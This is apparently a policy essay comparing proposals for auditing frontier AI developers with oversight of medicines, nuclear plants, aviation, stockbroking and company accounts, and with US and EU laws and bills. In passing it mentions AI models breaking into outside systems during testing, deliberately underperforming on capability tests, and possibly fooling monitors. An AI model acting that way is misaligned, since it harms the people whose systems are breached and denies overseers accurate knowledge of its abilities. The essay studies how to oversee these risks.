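Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and Anthropic says that recruiting enough expert auditors for a statistically meaningful experiment is nearly impossible. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if only two or three organisations could do the work. A public body could still choose the auditor and stop the developer from dismissing it, which would remove the incentive to be lenient that auditors had under Gujarat's old system.

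Having few clients could make that reward larger. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year, so it could survive losing one, but an AI auditor that loses one big developer might lose much of its income. However, Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, though they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor surely would.

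Changing who pays auditors won't be enough if the developer still decides whom to invite. The prospect of future invitations influenced even METR and Redwood's unpaid reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends new ways to pay auditors and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable ones.

Random re-checks are the hardest part to copy in AI audits. Two chemists who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, so a large difference suggests that one was careless or lying. But there is no agreed measure of a model's safety, so honest auditors can disagree. If their pay depended on matching a second auditor, they would have a reason to give the verdict they expected the other to give.

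Auditing games offer a way around this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could do this by secretly adding a few models with known faults, and a few without, to those an auditor examines. An auditor who hid a fault would risk being caught, since the regulator might have planted it, and the regulator would learn how often the auditor misses faults or raises false alarms. But developers would have to help build convincing decoys, and somebody at the company could tell the auditor which models were decoys. The regulator could also plant faults only of kinds that somebody had already imagined, so a good score wouldn't prove that the auditor could find a new kind.

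## How other dangerous industries are overseen, and the AI proposals modelled on them

Outsiders have checked other dangerous products for decades, though nobody yet routinely tests AI auditors by planting faults for them to find. Most proposals for overseeing frontier AI developers copy one of five American systems.

| Industry | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
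| Medicines | Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | FDA scientists, using the maker's own trials | The maker can't sell the drug |
| Nuclear power | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NRC inspectors, some of them based at the plant | A fine or a shutdown |
| Aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The FAA and employees of the manufacturer who act for it | The FAA refuses to certify the aircraft, or grounds it |
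| Stockbroking | FINRA, a private body, with a government agency's approval | FINRA's examiners | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| Company accounts | Boards that answer to the same government agency | An auditor that the company pays | The auditor refuses to approve the accounts |

### Medicines: proof before sale

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. Congress imposed this requirement after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The maker runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA's scientists examine the results.

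In September 1960 the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. At the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days if the FDA didn't object, and each of her requests restarted the 60 days. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases were American. In 1962 Congress ended the 60-day rule. The FDA now had to approve each drug before it could be sold, and companies had to prove that their drugs worked.

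Kelsey didn't know that thalidomide damaged unborn children, but she only had to conclude that the company hadn't proved its case. The same burden of proof would suit AI, because the developer has most of the information and would delay its own product by withholding evidence. Under the executive order of June 2026, by contrast, a developer that takes part can release its model when the review period ends, even if officials still have doubts.

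Haydn Belfield (2024) describes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* how such a system could grow in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs and later submit risk assessments. Eventually they might need permission to start training a model and separate permission to release it. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 is closer to the present debate in Congress. It would have independent auditors confirm that a model meets federal safeguards before its release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

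The main drawback of requiring proof before sale is delay. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, on top of years of trials. In July 2026, CAISSI's evaluators judged a free Chinese model about as capable as an OpenAI model that was six months older. If an American model had to go through a ten-month review, customers might be able to download something better by the time it was released. A workable review process for AI would have to be much faster than the FDA's, which would leave less time to find faults.

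### Nuclear power: inspectors who stay

In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines similar roles, since it tests the AI industry's models and represents the industry's interests abroad.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can watch the daily work instead of arriving for an announced visit. It reassigns them after some years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff.

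These inspectors didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC suspected that the lids of reactors like this one were cracking, and its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for a planned shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

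The NRC had inspectors on site and the legal power to close the plant. But the inspectors hadn't recognised years of warning signs, and the NRC's managers hesitated to use that power when it would have cost the company money.

Some AI companies have accepted a version of on-site inspection. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI promised to match it. A resident evaluator could have objected when OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the 27 June alarm, a month before METR and Redwood's reviewers arrived. But unlike an NRC inspector, an evaluator working under a voluntary promise has no regulator to call, and can only argue with the staff and perhaps tell the public afterwards.

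### An international agency

The nuclear industry has also inspired proposals for international oversight of AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Belfield proposes an AI equivalent that would set safeguards, monitor whether countries follow them and share the benefits of AI. Only countries with certified oversight of their own developers could import the most advanced chips. Inspectors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip running an undeclared training job would not respond in time.

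The proposal depends on whether governments can control AI through its hardware. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, but Belfield thinks chips are an even tighter one. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each piece of equipment that nuclear suppliers restrict, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. He concedes that his scenarios would make much less sense if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power.

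Recent evidence on American chip export controls is mixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best American models despite the controls. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had obtained restricted chips, which would mean the controls need better enforcement. Others suspected that it had trained Kimi K3 on the answers of American models, in which case controlling chips won't be enough.

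In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the sites that Iraq had declared but failed to detect the nuclear weapons programme it was pursuing elsewhere. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA sought wider rights to visit undeclared sites. An AI agency that inspected only the models and data centres it knew about would have the same weakness.

### Aviation: work delegated to the manufacturer

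Under the FAA's standards, a fault that could destroy an airliner should be expected less than once in a billion hours of flight. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers such as Boeing to do much of the checking on its behalf, while the manufacturers still pay their salaries.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made this software about four times as powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials who assessed the aircraft's safety didn't know that.

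In 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about important problems and hadn't passed them on, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. In Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39% said they had felt undue pressure. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who represents it and made it an offence to interfere with these representatives.

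AI developers also know their products better than any official does, so regulators will probably delegate some of the checking to them. The Boeing case suggests that the people who do this checking need protection from their managers, and that any significant change to the product has to reopen the assessment. The second condition would be hard to apply to Kwon and Casper's example of a model that a company trains a little further every day.

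Dario Amodei favours an agency on this model, and in June 2026 he published an essay together with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes what he proposes as a federal agency, similar to the FAA, with the legal power to block unsafe models.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, also likes the comparison. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him as saying that America "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". He leaves out that in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote the industry because promotion seemed to conflict with safety.

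Aviation's other great strength is independent accident investigation, which neither Amodei's agency nor Clayton's force would by itself provide. When an airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It doesn't regulate the industry, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as the manufacturer, and it chooses its own questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators had to agree their questions with OpenAI.

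### FINRA and the plan to copy it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nearly all firms that deal with the public must join and fund it. FINRA is called a self-regulatory organisation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can change them. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

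FINRA has a mixed reputation. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. This is the problem in the inspection model of a penalty *F* that is smaller than the gain *g*. Kahn also cites a consultancy, SLCG, that studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG found at least 13 firms that deserved the label, but FINRA gave it to none in the first year. SLCG advises lawyers in disputes over investments, so it isn't neutral either.

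On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. He writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI is probably only a few years away. The developers would pay for the new body, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception.

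At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before being offered in the United States, wherever they came from. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

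His competitors were surprisingly positive. Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed the idea, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk said it was a good starting point. The White House considered a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, in which the SEC would be the supervisor.

Despite Musk's public praise in July, the agreement didn't last. By mid-September Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had raised concerns with Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and had stalled it, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

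OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with its rivals (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. The authority would set standards for tests, incident reports and outside auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet explained how the authority would enforce them.

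### Too slow or too weak

The best-known opponent of the idea is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026. In August he argued that any agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He said models would wait in "long queues" for approval while China raced ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In July, Sacks had thought Hassabis's plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation. He later decided that the "self" in self-regulation was a "total fig leaf" for a new government regulator, according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, which is sympathetic to him.

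The wait for testing depends on the number of testing teams. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and every test takes 30 days. One team could test about 12 models a year, leaving 18 of the 30 waiting at the end of the year. Three teams could test them all, with short waits when several arrived together. Sacks would be right about queues at an agency as poorly funded as CAISI. But Hassabis wants the developers to pay for testing, and they could easily afford three teams.

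Kahn replies that regulation rarely destroys an industry, and gives the example of San Francisco, which has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The example is stronger evidence against the claim that rules always produce monopolies than against the worry about China, because San Francisco's restaurants don't compete with Chinese ones overseas.

Other critics think a FINRA for AI would be too weak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted that starting with voluntary tests was pragmatic but wanted independent audits and "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory tests. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said that conflicts of interest make self-regulation unviable.

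Thomas tries to answer both sides through the body's design. Membership would be compulsory. The supervising agency could demand a rule on a subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry's was inadequate, which would give companies a reason to write a good one quickly. Models would have to pass tests before internal use as well as before release. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. A charge on computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could threaten its budget.

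He doesn't simply want a government agency, for two reasons. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and Congress doesn't pay civil servants that much. A private board may also be harder for a politician to control, since the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

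Thomas's design is persuasive, but most of its strength comes from the law behind it. The body in the companies' own plan would resemble FINRA mainly in being funded by the industry. It would have no supervisor that could write a better rule, and any company could apparently decline to join. Such a body might still be useful for agreeing on tests.

### Enron and the auditors' auditor

The accord of September 2026 relies on auditors whom the companies hire, as American financial regulation has since the 1930s. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts and pay an outside auditor to check them.

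The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding huge debts from its shareholders. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services in 2000, and it could have lost both fees by disputing the accounts. The Gujarat trial later found the same incentive among much smaller firms.

Congress continued to let companies pay their own auditors but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee those auditors. The board inspects samples of auditors' work and can fine or ban them. Congress also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors instead of managers.

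In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the PCAOB judged that the auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion. Inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, and poor evidence doesn't mean that the accounts were false. Still, financial auditing often fails inspection even though it is a mature profession with agreed rules for measuring money. AI auditors have no agreed rules to work from and no inspectors checking their work.

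### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for adapting this system to AI. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, led the work, which had more than 40 contributors. Not all the contributors endorse every claim, and some work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and could gain business if the plan succeeds.

The auditors would check what a company says about its safety and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The plan grades audits by how much confidence an outsider can place in them.

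| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, chiefly about one system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, with risks across the whole company in view | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
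| 3 | Still fewer assumptions, and the full range of systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Non-public information could include the inner workings of models, training records, how a company divides its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. Some of it would be too sensitive to copy, so a few auditors might read it at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. METR and Redwood had some of this access when they reviewed the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI limited the review's scope, so the review is probably closer to the first level than the second.

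The levels are useful because "audit" can otherwise mean almost anything. A company can satisfy the White House Accord by hiring an external auditor, and the published milestones don't specify the level at which the auditor must work. According to the scale, nobody can yet carry out an audit that would catch a developer determined to deceive.

The plan favours private auditors over government ones because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the work themselves, and because companies already show secrets to private outsiders such as financial auditors and security testers. UK AISI has hired skilled staff, which weakens the first argument, at least for governments willing to pay such people properly. The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't apply to weapons, where government testers may know more than private auditors are allowed to.

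Brundage and his colleagues recommend that private auditors be overseen by an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB, whose standards the government would approve. They also recommend waiting periods before people can move between audit firms and developers. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a major new release. To create demand, governments could require audits for the AI they buy. That would affect companies that want government contracts, but a developer that could do without those contracts might still refuse to be audited.

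### Setting a standard before the science is ready

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, but nobody knows how to measure whether a frontier model is safe. Regulators in other industries have dealt with immature science in three ways.

The simplest kind of rule is a fixed limit, like the five degrees in the food code. Two inspectors with the same thermometer will reach the same verdict. For AI, the usual limit is on the computing power used in training. Thomas would apply his rules to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of models reach. He admits that this measures size rather than ability, and wants to replace it when better tests exist. A limit on a test score would be more direct, but developers could train their models to pass that test without making them safer.

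A regulator can instead require a process, such as testing for certain dangers, monitoring models during training and reporting incidents. It then doesn't need to know what numerical limit would be safe. The White House Accord takes this approach. It calls for teams, auditors and committees but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The weakness is that a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

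The third way is a safety case, a written argument in which the company gives evidence that its product is safe enough for a particular use. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A platform's owner has to identify what could go wrong and explain how it controls each danger, and can't operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. Belfield suggests something similar before large AI training runs.

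Suppose a developer claims its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model doesn't know enough, citing tests in which beginners did no better with it than without it. The reviewer would ask whether the model might have underperformed on purpose, as in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. To check, the developer could train the model on correct answers and test it again. If the model turned out to know a lot, the developer would need another argument, such as that its safeguards block these requests, and the reviewer would ask how many people had tried to get around them. Poor evidence for any claim the developer relies on would weaken its whole case.

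Safety cases suit a new technology because the developer has to think about its own product and the regulator doesn't have to foresee every design. But they require a reviewer who can find their flaws. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. AI companies that are sure of their own caution could make the same mistake.

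For now, a regulator would probably do best to require every frontier developer to follow certain processes, which it can already check, and to require a safety case for the worst dangers. It can add fixed limits as the tests improve.

### What a numerical goal would take

In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that, for someone living close to a nuclear plant, the risk of being killed outright by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. At the time, about 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. A second goal applies the same percentage to deaths from cancer.

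Nobody can observe a risk that small directly, so engineers divide it into parts. As a working target, the NRC accepts about one chance in 10,000 a year that a reactor's core will be badly damaged. To meet the goal, the containment building and the evacuation plan must keep a neighbour's chance of being killed if that happens to at most one in 200 (0.0001 × 0.005 = 0.0000005).

Engineers estimate the chance of core damage in the same way. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and its backup generators all fail one time in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives a one in 10,000 chance each year of losing both. The calculation works only if the failures are independent. They were not at Fukushima in 2011, where the earthquake cut off the outside power and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators.

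Experience suggests such estimates can be too optimistic. The world's nuclear power plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five large reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the NRC's target rate, though many of the reactors had other designs and regulators.

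If the 0.1% rule were applied to AI, everyone would count as a neighbour, so the rule would allow an average of 170 deaths a year among 340 million Americans. If the only danger were a disaster that killed a million Americans, its chance would have to stay below about one in 5,900 a year. Five developers would have to share this allowance because they all endanger the same people, and an equal split would limit each to about one in 29,000 a year.

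No developer could prove from its record that it met this limit, because it would need about 88,000 years without a disaster, by the rule used earlier for test runs. It would have to list the ways a disaster could happen and estimate the chance of each step, as nuclear engineers do. Somebody would also have to decide which deaths count, whether the goal should cover harms such as a collapse of the banking system, and how to divide the allowance when a new developer appears.

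The hardest part would be establishing whether the steps fail independently. Suppose that a model attempts a dangerous break-in once in 100 tests, that the monitoring misses one attempt in 100, and that the barriers around the test fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, a break-in would succeed unnoticed once in a million tests. But a model that can defeat the barriers may also be able to fool the monitor. If the two always failed together, the figure would be one in 10,000. Nobody has the data to say which figure is closer to the truth.

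Asking developers for such estimates would still be worthwhile. The NRC uses its goal to guide decisions and doesn't expect proof that each plant meets it. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show which safeguard matters most, and outsiders can challenge the assumptions once developers have written them down.

### Where the comparisons fail

All five systems oversee products that change slowly. An approved drug remains the same molecule, and an airliner may fly for 30 years after certification. An AI developer, however, can change a model in an afternoon. Audits that expire and continuous automatic monitoring would help, but they would also put the company under constant rather than occasional oversight.

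A regulator in these industries also knows what the product is for. The FDA approves a drug for particular illnesses, so trials can focus on patients with those illnesses. People use the same AI model to write poems, diagnose rashes and search for security flaws, and no trial can cover every use. It would be more realistic to test for a short list of the worst outcomes, as Hassabis proposes, and to leave ordinary uses to each sector's regulators.

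Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied accidents, and they study near misses too. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, with some protection from punishment, and they have sent in about two million reports. The AI break-ins of 2026 are only the beginning of such a record for AI. Regulators also can't wait for the first few cases of a disaster that kills a million people before they act.

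The most serious difference is that an AI model can do harm before it is released. A drug in a locked laboratory harms nobody outside it, and an uncertified airliner carries no passengers, so a check before sale can prevent the harm. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not been released and never would have been, so a body that tested models 30 days before release, as Hassabis suggests, would not have tested it. Thomas's tests before internal use would come earlier, but OpenAI was only testing the model when the break-in happened. Belfield's approval before training would come earlier still, but the model doesn't exist then, so a regulator could examine only the developer's plans and the precautions around the computers.

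## What current laws and bills require

No American law requires a frontier developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with independent audits that begin in 2028. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers the audits the law's main distinguishing feature. The European Union goes further by letting its officials order a company to fix a model or take it off the market.

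The strongest American rules exist only as bills. The main one is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. Anthropic has also written a bill and was circulating it privately in Congress when Politico published it in October.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Anthropic's draft |
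|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | As in California | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research |
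| Who sets the standard | The developer, but the AI Office can object | The developer | The developer | The developer, above a federal minimum | The developer |
| Who checks | The AI Office | No independent checker | No independent checker | An annual auditor and, for the biggest companies, a licensed verifier | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department |
| Who pays the checker | The European Commission | Nobody | Nobody | The developer | Usually the developer |
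| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours for an evaluator who finds an imminent risk |
| Heaviest sanction | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order | A court order that blocks the model |

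California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives at immediate risk.

### Whose standard

The laws in California and New York leave the level of safety to each company, which decides which dangers it will test for and how much risk it will accept. The state can sue a company that breaks its own rules, so these rules are stronger than a voluntary promise. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to stop training when a model reaches a certain test score. A company can also rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, provided it publishes the new version within 30 days.

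The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those large enough to affect all of society, but it doesn't set a limit on them either. Most big developers follow its code of practice, which lets them define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act. Unlike California's law, the Act lets its regulator, the AI Office, reject a company's reasoning and demand more. If the office does this often enough and publishes its reasons, its decisions could become the standard that the Act leaves out.

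The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting an acceptable level of risk. The bill would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

This standard would be difficult to apply. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. A reviewer who put the chance of disaster at 1% would pass the model, because the expected damage would be $10 billion. A reviewer who put it at 3% would fail the model, and nobody can currently measure such a risk well enough to say who is right. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count. The company and its customers would get most of them, but a disaster would harm people who had never used the model. The nuclear regulators' safety goal avoids this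 problem because it limits the risk to a plant's neighbours however useful the plant is.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation defends the bill's approach, arguing that detailed technical standards would soon be out of date if Congress wrote them into law. He is probably right about that, but Congress could still say how much risk to the public is too much.

### What the fines would deter

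The inspection model gives the largest gain that each fine would outweigh. Suppose a developer has $47 billion in annual revenue and, as in the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of getting caught.

| Penalty | Amount | Time the developer needs to earn it | Largest gain it would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York | $1 million | 11 minutes | $200,000 |
| A later violation in New York | $3 million | 34 minutes | $600,000 |
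| FRONTIER Act, for a violation that lasts 90 days | $90 million | 17 hours | $18 million |
| EU maximum | $1.41 billion | 11 days | $282 million |

Only a penalty of at least $250 million would deter the developer in that example. To reach that amount, California would have to prove 250 violations, and under the FRONTIER Act a single violation would have to last 250 days. The EU's maximum fine is more than five times that amount, but even that could not deter a company that expected to lose a position at the frontier worth $5 billion.

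These are maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose. But with an American fine, the official finding of guilt could matter more than the money. The EU's €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

The FRONTIER Act's fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, or about 8% of the roughly $129 million this developer earns daily. If the model in question brought in more than that share of its revenue, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. Executives would probably worry more about the bill's other penalty, a prison sentence of up to ten years for anyone who wilfully violates an order.

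### Models that stay inside the company

Laws in California and New York both cover internal deployment. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess the danger from using their own models, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that officials get the summary without the test results behind it, and that neither state has a way to check its accuracy. If a company reports no problems, the state therefore can't tell whether it looked for any.

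The AI Act deals with internal use less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, which seems to exclude models that the company keeps to itself. But Kwon and Casper point to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that help courts interpret it. Under this recital, a model should count as being on the market if the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Most models that a company connects to its own tools and computers would then fall under the Act.

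Even if the courts accept this reading, Kwon and Casper expect that when a company uses a model only internally, the AI Office will see mainly the company's general framework. The detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of what the model can do, are due when the company releases it.

New York requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to question but not what models those companies have. California has no register. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper criticise, would ban deploying models that break the rules, but only when a model leaves the company.

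The FRONTIER Act would provide stronger oversight, at least of the biggest companies. Its verifiers would have access to internal models, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's internal use. It would also require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which is about seven seconds of revenue for the developer that earns $47 billion a year.

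The bill would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Such incidents include "loss of control" of a model, which the bill doesn't define. The rule might have covered OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which the company had recorded by 12 August. If the break-in counted, the department would have known by 15 August, nearly four weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. However, the bill doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

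### Employees who report problems

Since officials can't see most internal models, they depend heavily on employees who can. California requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and monthly updates on the company's response, and it protects those employees from retaliation. Kwon and Casper note that these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed agents using the internet without permission might not qualify.

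Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection for whistleblowers in New York's RAISE Act. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

The FRONTIER Act has a serious gap in its treatment of whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives them no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But that channel wouldn't cover a company that falsified its paperwork without causing an incident, and nothing in the bill stops a company from firing an employee who reports. The sponsors' June discussion draft contained whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

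### How the FRONTIER Act would check developers

The bill provides for two kinds of checker. The first is an annual auditor for every "large" developer, meaning one with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor reports on whether the company has followed its own framework. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

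The second is an independent verification organisation, which "very large" developers must also hire. These developers have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. It needs a licence from a new under secretary at the Commerce Department and must report at least every six months. Its report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see it.

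Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors. The licence is meant to counter the temptation to be lenient. A verifier would lose it if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles Gujarat's random re-checks, though the bill doesn't require a set number of them.

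California has considered similar ideas. Under the first version of SB 813, from 2025, state-approved private bodies would certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, was an attempt to make AI auditors enrol with the state.

The verifier can recommend changes, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The bill penalises a developer that doesn't answer, but it is much less clear what happens to one that answers and rejects the advice. Future regulations might settle this. As the bill stands, the main threat to such a developer is that the verifier must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

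The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Final orders must be public, apart from sensitive details, and each order must state what the company has to do to have it lifted.

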